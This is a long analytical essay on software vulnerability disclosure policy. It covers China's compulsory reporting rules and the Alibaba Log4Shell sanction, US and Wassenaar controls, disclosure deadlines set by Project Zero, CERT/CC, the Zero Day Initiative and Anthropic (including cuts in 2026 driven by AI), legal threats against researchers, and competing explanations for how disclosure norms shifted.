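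In 2021 a vendor that refused to comply risked a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. An organisation that broke the publication rules risked a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and the loss of its licence or website, and the people responsible could face smaller fines. Haynes Boone's *Strictest Amendment to China's Cyber Security Law in Effect* reports that an amended Cybersecurity Law raised penalties from January 2026, so those figures are probably out of date. *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide by Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), still lists the vulnerability rules as part of Chinese law.

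### Who has to report

Accounts of the rules disagree about whether individual researchers must report to the government. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), both companies and researchers must. Benincasa's article originally said that researchers had to report within 48 hours. A correction changed this to organisations doing business in China, but the article's conclusion still says that Chinese law requires researchers to report. Cary and Del Rosso write that independent researchers are "not expressly required" to report, but suggest in a footnote that people who find flaws in another company's code are.

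The text supports the narrower reading. Article 7 requires providers of network products to report flaws within two days, and Article 10 only encourages everyone else to report them. Duan and Xie advised their clients the same way.

The distinction is harder to apply to employed researchers. Many of China's best-known finders have worked for companies such as Tencent that sell their own software. In *Dragon Tails*, a study for the Atlantic Council, Scott, Bracket and colleagues (2022) point out that the rules do not specify how close a person's ties to a vendor must be, or how serious a flaw must be, before the duty applies. They suspect the vagueness is deliberate, because it lets officials decide later whom to punish.

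An independent researcher may legally keep a flaw to himself. But if he tells a vendor that obeys the rules, the vendor will report it to the ministry within two days. Cary and Del Rosso conclude that the result is "near total collection of software vulnerabilities discovered in China". That seems too strong, since they could confirm only that some foreign companies comply, and a foreign open-source project with no business in China has no obvious duty to report.

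### Alibaba and Log4Shell

On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, of Alibaba's cloud security team, emailed one such project to report a flaw in Log4j, a free program for keeping logs that the Apache Software Foundation maintains. Companies had built Log4j into an enormous range of products, and by some estimates one in ten digital systems was vulnerable. An attacker could trigger the flaw, which became known as Log4Shell, by typing a message into the chat of a Minecraft game. By 9 December Chen had written to Apache again to warn that people were discussing the flaw on security forums.

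Later that month, the industry ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats, complaining that the company had not reported the flaw to the ministry promptly. Scott and colleagues argue that Alibaba had followed normal practice for coordinated disclosure, or come very close to it. It had told the people who could fix the flaw and kept the details private for a short time.

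The legal basis for the punishment is uncertain. Benincasa treats it as the first robust enforcement of the new rules and says that Alibaba also paid a fine, while Scott and colleagues mention only the suspension. An anonymous source told them that the ministry had more likely relied on Alibaba's partnership contract, and the Wall Street Journal reported the same. But the 2021 rules would also have applied if Alibaba's own products contained Log4j, because Article 7 would then have required it to tell Apache at once and the ministry within two days. Alibaba seems to have told only Apache. The government was also in conflict with Alibaba over other matters, and had fined it $2.8 billion for antitrust violations that April.

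Whatever the legal basis, other Chinese companies could see that reporting a flaw only to its maintainer carried a risk. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated Log4Shell, worried that the sanction would discourage researchers from coordinated disclosure. Because the suspension penalized the company, its most likely effect was on what employers let their researchers do. Benincasa contrasts the suspension with the treatment of Pinduoduo, an online retailer. According to information that emerged in 2023, Pinduoduo had assembled about 100 engineers and managers to look for flaws in Android phones so that it could spy on users. It faced no regulatory penalty, although Article 4 appears to forbid what it did.

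### Whether Chinese researchers stopped reporting to vendors

If the rules frightened researchers, vendors should have begun to credit fewer Chinese finders. Scott and colleagues tested this with public records from five companies. They labelled each credited organisation by country, counted credits by month, and looked for a change in July 2020, when compulsory reporting first appeared in a draft law; in July 2021, when the rules came out; and in September 2021, when they took effect.

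| Company | Records | Change in Chinese credits at the three dates |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 14,740 | No significant change |
| Microsoft | 4,355 | Sharp fall in July 2020 |
| Red Hat (open-source software) | 3,307 | No significant change, but an earlier fall in 2017 |
| VMware | 1,363 | No significant change |
| F5 | 335 | No Chinese organisations credited at any time |

At Microsoft, credits to Chinese organisations fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July and stayed near that level. Scott and colleagues used a statistical model to predict Chinese credits from the earlier trend in those credits and from credits to everyone else. The model predicted about 27 a month after June 2020, but the actual average was about 11, an estimated fall of 61% (95% interval 37% to 86%).

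The model could detect a change in July 2020 but could not identify the cause, so Scott and colleagues looked at individual companies. They found that Qihoo 360 accounted for nearly the whole drop, with 691 of the 1,090 Chinese credits before July 2020 and only 11 afterwards. On 5 June 2020 the US Commerce Department had put Qihoo 360 on its Entity List, which restricts trade with listed companies. Scott and colleagues think this explains the fall better than the Chinese rules do. They also considered Microsoft's cuts to some bounties, but the July cut came ten days after Qihoo 360's credits had collapsed, and other finders kept reporting the same type of flaw.

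Benincasa suggests a third explanation, the departure of key researchers. Yuki Chen, who accounted for nearly 70% of the reports from Qihoo 360's leading team, left in 2020 with some colleagues to found Cyber Kunlun. Qihoo 360's reports to Microsoft then dropped while the new firm's steadily rose, and between 2021 and 2023 Cyber Kunlun supplied over 40% of all Chinese reports to Microsoft. Qihoo 360's addition to the US Entity List may have prompted the departures, but neither account establishes this. For a few months after July 2020, Microsoft also published more flaws credited to individuals, to organisations without a known country, or to nobody. Scott and colleagues suggest that Microsoft was clearing a backlog of Qihoo 360's reports without naming the company. Some of those credits might instead belong to researchers who were between employers.

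Red Hat's figures raise the same difficulty. Chinese credits there fell in early 2017, years before the rules, and Qihoo 360 again accounted for most of the drop. The team found no clear cause. Because so many reports come from a few people, one person's resignation can be mistaken for the effect of a law.

Scott and colleagues concluded that national rules can affect the supply of research, but that the effect was smaller and less consistent than they had expected. They acknowledged that their model used one predictor, though its developers recommend at least five, and that companies often publish a flaw long after someone reports it. The study appeared in September 2022, only a year after the rules took effect, so it would have missed a slow decline. Benincasa's longer series gives some reason to doubt that a collapse followed, since Chinese researchers contributed 27% of the vulnerabilities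 reported to Apple, Android and Microsoft between 2017 and 2023. But that figure combines the years before and after the rules took effect.

Credit counts also don't show whether the Chinese government has a copy of each flaw, which is what the rules were most likely to change. A researcher who reports a flaw to Microsoft gets the same credit either way.

### Where the reports go

Cary and Del Rosso traced who receives copies of the reports. They relied on Chinese regulations, membership lists and the databases' websites, because only Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number can use the industry ministry's platform. The ministry must share reports with the police ministry and China's national computer emergency team. The team runs its own database, whose partners include the Beijing office of a Ministry of State Security bureau and Beijing Topsec, a military contractor connected to the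 hack of the American health insurer Anthem.

The Ministry of State Security also has a separate database, which companies join voluntarily as a commercial choice. In 2023 it had 151 corporate members. Once a company joins, its researchers have a quota to meet. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso calculated that members supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, based on the membership requirements rather than a count of actual submissions.

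Intelligence officers could see the reports through these routes, but that doesn't show they used them. Microsoft said in 2022 that the rules had "likely" contributed to a rise in zero-day attacks by Chinese groups. Cary and Del Rosso find this plausible but concede that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. In 2017, the security company Recorded Future had already found signs that the Ministry of State Security was delaying publication of serious flaws in its database while its hackers might be using them.

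The rules also have some defensive value. They require vendors to fix flaws and warn customers, and encourage vendors to pay finders. Cary and Del Rosso acknowledge that Chinese security firms could block attacks before a patch exists if the firms can read the reports, but could not confirm that they have this access.

The public sees less than before. The emergency team's database used to publish a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems, which run factories and power plants, but it published only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso infer that the ministry is not passing reports on to vendors, since a vendor's patch would have triggered publication. One foreign company told them that it reported its own flaws to the ministry, received nothing back about flaws that others had found, and saw reports from China fall significantly. Edwards's *Red Vulns Rising* compares the Chinese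 databases with the international CVE list and finds that the emergency team's database published fewer flaws missing from that list after the rules. The intelligence ministry's database had slowed nearly a year earlier and recently sped up again. Edwards warns that changes in how the databases match their entries to the list may explain part of this.

Moussouris worried most that other countries would copy China, because a central store of unfixed flaws is an attractive target for thieves. People from more than 50 organisations raised the same objection to the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires vendors to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. They complained that dozens of government agencies would gain access to unfixed flaws. The European duty is narrower than China's because it does not cover flaws known only to a researcher and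 the vendor.

### How the United States decides which flaws to keep

The US government does not require private finders or vendors to hand over newly found flaws. Its Vulnerabilities Equities Process covers flaws that its own agencies find or acquire. Officials from several agencies review the serious ones case by case, weighing a flaw's value for spying or attack against the danger to people who use the product. They then decide whether to keep it secret or tell the vendor. The White House published the charter in November 2017, and Britain, Australia and Canada have made parts of their own procedures public.

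This restrains agencies more than researchers, who remain free to publish what they find on their own. Under the charter, however, a non-disclosure agreement with a private supplier can limit what the government tells a vendor. The terms on which an agency buys an exploit may therefore determine what the vendor is told, before officials have weighed the public's interest. Scott and colleagues add that public documents do not make clear how agencies handle flaws they learn about in information-sharing groups.

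The American process can be worse than the Chinese rules for users of a flawed product in one respect: when American officials decide to keep a flaw, the vendor isn't told about it, whereas the vendor usually already knows about a flaw reported under the Chinese rules. But the Chinese rules cover many more flaws, including those found by people who never wanted to deal with a government.

### Export controls on intrusion software

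Western governments have also tried to control who may receive an exploit. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls, agreed to restrict trade in the technology behind "intrusion software", aiming at companies that sold spying tools to repressive governments. In 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed rules to apply the agreement, and security researchers and companies protested. A spying tool and a bug report can contain the same technical information, so a researcher might have needed a licence to send an exploit to a foreign vendor. The department took the issue back to the other members, and in December 2017 the group exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response.

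The researchers' victory was incomplete. Later American rules still require exporters to check whether a recipient is connected to a government before sharing some security information, according to Linklaters' *US China tech between an IT rock and a hard place*. Microsoft asked the Commerce Department to remove or change this requirement, but the department refused, citing national security and foreign policy. Linklaters sees a practical conflict with China's rules, because an American company that sells software in China may have two days to report a flaw to a Chinese ministry and may need an American licence first.

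## Fixed deadlines, legal protection and who paid for them

In China, a finder who wants to publish a flaw before there is a fix needs two ministries to agree, and most bounty programmes require the vendor's agreement. Some finders instead give the vendor a publication date when they report a flaw, and keep to it whatever the vendor does. Google, the US government and the customers of a security firm have all paid for this practice. Finders also need some protection from lawsuits and prosecution. That protection mostly came later and was paid for by others.

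Finders without a policy had to wait and make threats. In October 2011 one of them reported a flaw to the software maker CyberLink and sent it exploit code. CyberLink updated the product in November, but the exploit still worked, and in December the finder published the code after getting no further reply. Ruohonen, Hyrynsalmi and Leppänen include a log of this case in *A Mixed Methods Probe into the Direct Disclosure of Software Vulnerabilities*. They read 4,867 entries in a public collection of exploits and concluded that many vendors were still reluctant to deal with finders in the early 2010s. Their sample included only finders who published an exploit, so it probably overstates how often vendors behaved badly.

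### How the clock works

Google set up Project Zero in 2014 to look for zero-days in widely used products, including those of other companies. For over a decade, Google's researchers had let vendors choose when vulnerabilities were made public. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019). The new team gave vendors 90 days from the report before publishing.

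From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero's rule was "90+30". If a vendor released a patch within 90 days, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users had time to install the patch. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a patch on day 47 and publication on day 77. If there was no patch by day 90, the team published that day, unless the vendor had committed to a fix within the next 14 days. If attackers were already using the flaw, the vendor had seven days instead of 90.

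A vendor could not keep a Project Zero report secret by rejecting it, as it could on HackerOne. If the vendor said it would not fix a flaw, Project Zero published the details with its own assessment of the vendor's answer.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) still uses the 45-day limit it adopted in 2000, but treats it as a default. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC negotiates other dates with vendors when necessary, allows more time for changes to a technical standard or the core of an operating system, and may decide not to publish. It may also tell its sponsors, and people who can help fix a flaw, about the flaw before publication. The Defense Department was a sponsor in 2000, so a government funder could learn about flaws early, as the Chinese ministries do, though nobody had to report flaws to CERT/CC.

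The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and now belongs to the security company Trend Micro, gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw. According to its *Disclosure Policy*, if the deadline passes without a fix or a reasonable explanation, it publishes a limited advisory with guidance on protection. It may publish after 15 business days if it cannot reach the vendor. Vendors get only 30 to 90 days to replace a faulty patch. The initiative promises that no flaw will be "kept quiet" because a vendor does not want to deal with it. Trend Micro's customers, who pay for the work, may get protective filters early.

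### Shorter deadlines because of AI

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announced, within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, the vendor, the product and the date the deadline would expire. Willis (2025) wanted the notices to warn companies that build other firms' code into their own products, because these companies often take months to pass on a fix. He said the notices would not help attackers because they contained no technical details.

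That assurance looks weaker now. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit from a rough idea of the flaw, before the public patch came out. Project Zero's notices are vaguer, often naming only a component such as "Image Codecs", but an attacker with AI tools can search a whole component with little effort.

On 13 November 2026, Project Zero replaced "90+30" with a flat limit, announced in *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026). It now publishes the details of every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not it has been fixed. The limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The team was finding several flaws a week in products where it had once found a few a year, and could no longer negotiate with vendors over each one. Silvanovich also argued that attackers were increasingly likely to find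 the same flaw during the delay, and that they could work out an exploit from a patch almost at once, so holding back the details for another 30 days gave users a false sense of security.

The flat 90-day rule delays publication longer than the old rule did when a vendor fixes a flaw in under 60 days. A flaw patched on day 47 used to be published on day 77, and is now published on day 90. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public log of its reports, listed 57 flaws that the team had reported in 2026 and closed by 3 November. Vendors had dealt with 33 of them in under 60 days, so those would have been published sooner under the old rule. The 30-day limit will be much harder to meet, since only 19 of the 57 took 30 days or less. The true share that took 30 days or less is probably lower, because the 57 leave out flaws that vendors had not yet fixed.

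Three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, announced shorter deadlines of its own. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives maintainers 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, down from 90, starting with reports made in January 2027. The company will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, and the new limits do not cover AI findings that no human has reviewed.

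| Who sets the deadline | Time allowed | What can change the date |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | Active attacks, earlier publication by others, a vendor's request to publish, or a rare exception |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Negotiation, active attacks, or fixes that require changes to a standard or core system |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days; 30 to 90 for faulty patches | Its own decision, in rare cases |
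| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | Active attacks, or negotiation over fixes that cannot be quick |

Anthropic's figures show a large backlog of unpatched flaws. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or 12%. In May, it had reported 1,596 and knew of 97 patches. Outside security firms had checked 1,862 of the 5,087 flaws. The other 3,225 went to maintainers without that check and may include false alarms. Anthropic also publishes a hash of each finding, as Charlie Miller did with his exploit in 2006, so that outsiders can later check the details against the hash.

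Some of the serious flaws had already passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline. Anthropic had not published them and gave their maintainers 30 more days. The leniency is understandable, since many maintainers are volunteers who had not asked for thousands of reports, but a deadline puts little pressure on a vendor if the finder doesn't enforce it.

Enforcing a fixed deadline could do more harm than it used to. Google Project Zero argued that publishing an unfixed flaw hardly helped attackers, partly because turning a report into a working attack took a lot of effort and partly because so few flaws were published unfixed. AI has reduced that effort, and Anthropic may soon have hundreds or thousands of unfixed flaws past their deadline.

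Others want people to keep more control over the date. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, wrote for the software vendor Red Hat that AI's speed should not override a process that depends on human trust. Under OpenAI's plan for flaws found by AI, maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*. That protects maintainers from facing many deadlines at once, but it brings back the old problem of vendors that never fix a flaw.

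### Whether deadlines speed up fixes

Vendors usually meet Google Project Zero's deadlines. The team counted 1,927 flaws between February 2015, when it introduced the 14-day grace period, and July 2025. Vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. The team published the remaining 60, or 3%, without a patch.

The grace period accounts for much of that success. Before February 2015 the team had published 35 of 204 flaws unpatched, about 17%. Since then vendors have missed the original 90-day deadline for 298 of 1,927, about 15%, nearly the same share. The new policy has no grace period, so unless vendors patch faster, the team will publish more flaws unpatched.

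These figures don't show that the deadline made vendors faster. Project Zero's evidence for that is two examples it chose, both of unnamed vendors. One responded 40% faster over seven years, and the other doubled how often it issued security updates. The Zero Day Initiative was also judging its own policy when it wrote, in *new disclosure timelines for bugs from faulty patches*, that cutting its limit from 180 to 120 days helped reduce the time vendors took.

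Better evidence comes from outside both teams. In a 2010 article in *Information Systems Research*, Ashish Arora and colleagues analysed flaws handled by CERT and estimated that disclosure made a vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. They measured the effect of publication, and the threat of publication might have a different effect.

Deadlines may delay other fixes, even if they speed up the ones they cover. Vendors told Project Zero that a strict limit would lead them to fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones reported without a deadline. The team replied that more researchers should set deadlines, so that vendors would have to rank flaws by potential harm. That would work only if vendors had enough staff to handle all the reports, and many open-source projects don't have enough.

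The log of 2026 reports suggests that some vendors could be quicker. FreeType, an open-source project for displaying fonts, closed four reports within four days, and Linux kernel developers never took more than 31 days. Imagination, which designs graphics chips, took between 84 and 101 days. Some of that difference reflects how hard the fixes were and who had to test them. The log records when a fix first reached a user's device for only 11 of the 57 flaws, so meeting the deadline does not show that users were safe.

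### Why Google paid for strict disclosure

@stake and ISS backed down when research upset a company they dealt with. Google, by contrast, has paid Project Zero for 12 years to publish flaws in the products of some of the world's largest companies. This is the clearest case of corporate money making disclosure stricter.

Google had commercial reasons. Its customers reach its services through Windows computers and iPhones, so a flaw in Microsoft's or Apple's software can expose Google's users. Of the 44 reports still within their deadline on 3 November 2026, 33 concerned Apple products. Google also has little to lose by publishing a rival's flaws. Microsoft complained in January 2015 that Google had published a Windows flaw two days before a scheduled patch, though Microsoft had asked it to wait. Project Zero introduced the grace period the next month.

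The team does not seem to go easier on Google, which suggests that embarrassing rivals is not its main aim. Six flaws in its log were past their deadline on 3 November, and five were in Google's own Android and Pixel products. Google had known about two of the Pixel flaws since 17 March. The team also says it gives Google no head start on fixing flaws it finds in other companies' software. The overdue flaws reflect badly on Google as a vendor, but a team that had to protect its employer's image would be unlikely to list them in public.

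The public rule probably matters as much as the motive. Google pays the researchers, but a manager who wanted to hold back a flaw would have to make a visible exception. By July 2025, Google Project Zero had extended the deadline for 10 of 2,103 flaws. The longest extension, to 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the processors of most of the world's computers, including Google's. The researchers' reputations also help, because they publish under their own names and could find work elsewhere if Google began to censor them. But Google can change the rule or close the team.

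In early 2021 the rule conflicted with a government's interests. Google had published research on a hacking campaign that used 11 zero-days against iPhones, Android phones and Windows computers, without saying who was responsible or whom they were targeting. That March, Patrick Howell O'Neill reported in MIT Technology Review that the hackers were running a counter-terrorism operation for a Western government, and that Google's action had shut it down. Some Google employees thought such operations should be off limits, while others thought the company had to protect its users from any attacker.

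Agencies pay exploit brokers to keep flaws secret, but Google did not keep these flaws secret for an ally's benefit. Four of Project Zero's ten deadline extensions went to flaws from this research, and the details came out after 23 to 101 days instead of seven. Project Zero gives no reasons for the extensions, so they are weak evidence that the government's interest had any influence. Google risked less by annoying an intelligence service than a small firm would if it sold that service two exploits a year.

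### Legal threats and the reforms that followed

Universities also paid people to publish flaws. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) reports that security conferences now regularly accept papers describing attacks, which were once more controversial. An academic who published such a paper had no commercial client to offend, but the company whose product was at fault could still sue.

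The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 made it illegal in the United States to bypass the technical locks on copyrighted works or to distribute tools for doing so. In September 2000 a music industry group, the Secure Digital Music Initiative, offered up to $10,000 to anyone who could defeat its proposed protections for digital music. Edward Felten of Princeton University and his colleagues did so, but gave up the prize because it came with a confidentiality agreement, as Jonathan Leitschuh later did with Zoom's bounty. In April 2001 the group warned them by letter that publication could lead to legal action under the Act, and they withdrew their paper from a workshop.

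The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group funded largely by donations, helped the researchers sue for the right to publish. The industry then said it had never intended to sue them, and the researchers presented the paper that August. A judge dismissed the case in November without ruling on whether such a paper was legal.

On 16 July 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, in Las Vegas after he spoke at DEF CON about weaknesses in e-book protection. His employer, ElcomSoft, sold a program that removed copy restrictions from Adobe's e-books, and Adobe had complained to the authorities. Adobe dropped its support for the prosecution within days, amid protests. Prosecutors later dropped the charges against Sklyarov in return for his cooperation, and a jury acquitted ElcomSoft in December 2002.

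Prosecutors had charged Sklyarov over the program, not the talk, but some researchers took the arrest as a warning. That August, the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson announced that he had broken a system for protecting digital video but would not publish the details because he feared legal action under American law. His decision is known only because he announced it, so similar cases may have gone unrecorded.

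The Act lets the Librarian of Congress grant exemptions, which lapse after three years unless renewed. Felten was among the academics who asked for one covering security research, and the Librarian granted it in October 2015. At first it covered mainly consumer devices, cars and some medical devices, and most of it took effect only a year later. The 2018 version removed the limits on types of device. The exemption lets a researcher bypass a lock for good-faith research, but it does not cover distributing a tool for doing so.

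Researchers also risked prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes access to a computer without authorisation. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Its definition of such research, taken from the copyright exemption, requires researchers to try to avoid harm and to use what they learn mainly to improve security. The policy does not protect someone who looks for flaws in order to extort money from the owner.

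The 2022 policy protects researchers only from federal charges. Companies can still sue under the same Act, prosecutors can still bring charges under state laws, and a later administration could withdraw the policy. Neither reform would have stopped Cisco and ISS from suing Michael Lynn, because the companies' case relied on trade secrets. The copyright exemption works best for products that researchers can buy and take apart. They generally need the owner's permission to test software that runs on a company's servers, which has led to calls for a safe harbour for people who test AI systems.

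## Whether money changed the norms or hackers did

In 1993 many people who found a flaw posted it on Bugtraq in full. Twenty years later the usual advice was to tell the vendor first, and many finders worked under terms that let someone else decide what they could publish. Government and corporate money entered the field over the same two decades, but the timing alone does not show that it caused the change.

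There are at least four explanations for the change in norms. Companies and governments may have bought the cooperation of hackers who would otherwise have kept publishing. Hackers may have built the new norms themselves because they wanted respect and an income. The worms of 2001 to 2003 and the attacks of September 2001 may have made open publication hard to defend, whoever was paying. Or few individuals may have changed, and those willing to sell their work went quiet while those who liked publishing stayed visible.

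Each explanation implies a different order of events, which the table allows a reader to check roughly.

| Years | Rules and habits of disclosure | Money for finders |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–1999 | Bugtraq carries full details; CERT waits for vendors | Salaries for other work; Netscape's bounty, which few companies copy |
| 2000 | RFPolicy asks finders to contact vendors first; CERT sets its 45-day limit | The L0pht joins @stake |
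| 2001–2003 | Microsoft's coalition, the Christey–Wysopal draft and its successor | More security jobs; iDefense starts buying flaws |
| 2004–2009 | The Zero Day Initiative publishes flaws once vendors fix them | Mozilla's bounty; the Zero Day Initiative; Charlie Miller's exploit sale |
| 2010–2015 | Bounty terms let vendors refuse publication; Project Zero sets a 90-day limit | Google's and Microsoft's bounties; bounty platforms; brokers advertise prices |

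### Co-optation

Bounties came too late to have created the norm of telling vendors first. *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (2018) dates the spread of vendors' own programmes to the early 2010s, about ten years after hackers and companies had put coordinated disclosure in writing. The 2002 draft standard noted that vendors seldom paid finders.

Salaries and consulting fees fit the timing better. In his 2012 essay on the exploit market, Schneier argued that publishing was the obvious choice as long as people who found vulnerabilities mainly gained notoriety. "Responsible disclosure" took years to replace it, and he thought it lasted because successful finders could now win lucrative consulting work, and a reputation for responsibility helped them get it. Schneier had watched this happen but gave no figures. He was also explaining why the norm lasted, and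 hackers could have started it for other reasons.

Bozzini rejects the idea of "simple cooptation". In *The regimes of ethical hacking*, he argues that dealings between hackers and companies made hacking normal work, turned habits into written standards, and gave flaws a price. Broader social trends and existing practices also shaped these dealings. The order of events supports him on the standards, and some of the material in his project's archive at the University of Fribourg also supports his account. An article by Austin Bunn from November 1997, listed in the archive, already described hackers moving into the mainstream "and into money", more than four years before Microsoft began hiring from the L0pht's circle. But other hackers saw such jobs as a change of sides. According to another entry in the archive, a group of black hats declared war in 2001 on white hats who had gone to work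 for security firms.

The labour studies, including Ellis and Stevens's account of bounty hunting as piecework, describe companies as holding the power. Plantin and Hurel (2025), in *The platformization of cybersecurity*, sum up this literature as showing that the large platforms took control of rewards and the timing of disclosure. A few hunters report often and earn well, while most report little and earn little or nothing.

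These studies describe bounties once they had become common, so they are better evidence of who holds power now than of how the norms arose. Bozzini accepts much of their description, writing in *How Vulnerabilities Became Commodities* (2023) that bounties had "turned ethical hacking into labor". He and the labour scholars disagree mainly about whether companies imposed the arrangement or hackers helped to create it.

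Plantin and Hurel's own interviews suggest that hunters keep some bargaining power. They spoke to 13 people who managed bounty programmes for companies and one non-profit. One manager said that many hunters begin their reports by stating that they intend to disclose within 90 days. The company then asks to see the hunter's draft blog post and tries to change it. Hunters in private programmes have usually signed a non-disclosure agreement and cannot bargain this way. The managers may be more contented than most, because Plantin and Hurel found some of them through customer testimonials on the platforms' websites.

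Co-optation explains why HackerOne and Bugcrowd let vendors refuse publication even after a fix, which the standards of 2000 to 2003 cannot explain because they only delayed publication. Telang and Hydari (2025) argue in *Balancing Secrecy and Transparency in Bug Bounty Programs* that such secrecy can delay patches and leave users uninformed. Vendors gained this power through bounty contracts, so money is a more plausible cause of it than of vendor-first reporting.

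### Hackers who wrote the rules

Some hackers followed or proposed the norms before companies required them, as one would expect if hackers built them. Rain Forest Puppy wrote RFPolicy before Microsoft formed its coalition. The security firm eEye found the flaw that the Code Red worm later used, told Microsoft in May 2001, and waited until 18 June for a patch before publishing, according to PCWorld's *Motives of Code Red Bug Hunters Questioned*. Critics still complained that eEye had published too many details.

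Hackers also helped create the bounties. Miller and his colleagues demanded payment in March 2009, and Google began paying for Chrome flaws the next year. In Decipher's oral history *Uprising in the Valley*, a member of the Chrome effort recalled drawing on the instincts of hackers already at Google, including their sense that money was not the only motive. Katie Moussouris, who was hacking in the 1990s, later created some of the largest bounties and co-edited the international standards on disclosure, as she told The Record in *Katie Moussouris*.

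Goerzen and Coleman argue that hackers had laid the groundwork for their own careers before demand for security expertise grew after 2001. They think it is unclear whether employers would otherwise have treated hackers as credible experts. Their argument about reputation is persuasive, but companies may still have co-opted the hackers they hired. The hackers at Google were its employees, and Moussouris brought bounties to Microsoft while she worked there. When a hacker also represents the company, we can't tell from the order of events whose interests the rule served.

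The content of the rules is better evidence than who wrote them. The "No More Free Bugs" campaign asked for money but not for secrecy, which many vendors added. Chrome's programme, which hackers helped to design, publishes its reports automatically. This is only one programme, and Google may have had its own reasons for openness, but the fact that hackers wanted to be paid does not by itself explain why so many programmes forbid publication.

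Hackers had never agreed that flaws should be public. SensePost's *Like deja-vu (all over again)* (2009) compared Miller's campaign with the anti-security movement of 2001. Miller wanted to be paid and the earlier movement wanted to keep exploits underground, but neither would give flaws away. Measuring the change in norms from the openness of Bugtraq leaves out the hackers who never posted there.

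### Worms and the attacks of September 2001

If outside shocks changed the norms, little should have changed before the middle of 2001, and after that people should have changed whether or not anyone paid them. But CERT's 45-day limit, RFPolicy and Marcus Ranum's attack on full disclosure, which the Fribourg archive dates to 1999, all came earlier.

The worms did revive the argument over full disclosure. *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil* (Levy, 2001) defended publication against critics on 15 August, a few weeks after Code Red. Five days later, *Policing the Virus Defenders* (Fisher, 2001) reported that Russ Cooper of NTBugtraq wanted to set up a Responsible Disclosure Forum to assess each new flaw. Both articles appeared before 11 September. They are hard to reconcile with a commentary in the University of Fribourg's archive, which says that anger over full disclosure had been quiet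 for months until Scott Culp's October essay revived the debate.

After the worms, Mark Joseph Edwards (2001) reported in *Information Anarchy* that Microsoft was working with other industry leaders on a consensus against publishing exploit details. The worms gave Microsoft a better argument for a policy that already suited it, so the shock and the company's interests probably changed the norms together.

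David Litchfield is the best example of someone who changed his mind because of a worm. Within days of the worm, *Slammer Worm Raises Bigger Security Questions* (Fisher, 2003) reported that he feared his future code might help a more damaging one. He had co-founded a security company with a reputation to protect, but there is no sign that a client or vendor asked him to reconsider.

Some people disputed that publication had caused the damage. One reply to Culp blamed administrators who had not patched their systems. In December 2004 the mathematician D. J. Bernstein made a more general objection on Bugtraq, answering a critic of disclosure who had cited three flaws that intruders exploited after publication and concluded that publication caused the intrusions. Bernstein pointed out that most of the intrusions reported to CERT came months or years after publication, and said the critic had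 confused sequence with cause. His objection weakens the case against full disclosure but not the claim that the worms changed opinion, since people can act on a bad inference.

The September 11 attacks seem to have affected researchers mainly by increasing the money available. Goerzen and Coleman write that the security industry grew partly because of the attacks, even as the dotcom boom collapsed, and that some hackers went to work for the government. Schneier had heard that officials inside the NSA who wanted to fix flaws had largely won the argument by 2000 and lost it after the attacks. This is hearsay about a secret agency, but if it is right, the attacks also increased the demand for exploits, and it makes little sense to treat the attacks and state money as rival causes.

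### Sellers who never published

Sorting implies that people mostly keep their habits while newcomers fill the new jobs. It also implies that people were selling exploits long before the public could see prices, which stayed hidden because sellers didn't advertise.

Exploit sales are older than the published price lists. Miller sold his exploit in 2006, Forbes printed a price list in 2012, and Zerodium published its own in 2015. A commenter on Schneier's 2012 essay, "simon", who claimed to be an exploit broker, wrote that business had been "very steady since 2001". Nobody can check this, and a broker has reasons to make the trade sound ordinary. Still, part of what looked like a turn towards secrecy around 2012 was probably outsiders learning about an existing market. The market may also have matured since Miller's account, as Schneier thought.

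There is better evidence that bounties brought in new people. For *Ready to hack* (2024), a study of the Swiss industry, Perrig interviewed hunters, platform managers and companies' security chiefs, and observed the training of beginners. Perrig argues that the platforms had no ready workforce. They trained young people with online exercises and videos, reduced the search for simple flaws to standard instructions, and used rankings to make hunters compete. They also formed alliances with industry, armies and universities, which gave beginners a route to a career. People who learned the work this way had never practised full disclosure, so they did not have to abandon it.

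Such newcomers may sincerely believe in reporting to vendors. Noordegraaf and Weulen Kranenbarg interviewed people who had started ethical hacking when young, and found that one of their motives was a sense of moral duty to report flaws. Interviews with ethical hackers cannot show how many young people with the same skills chose to sell flaws instead.

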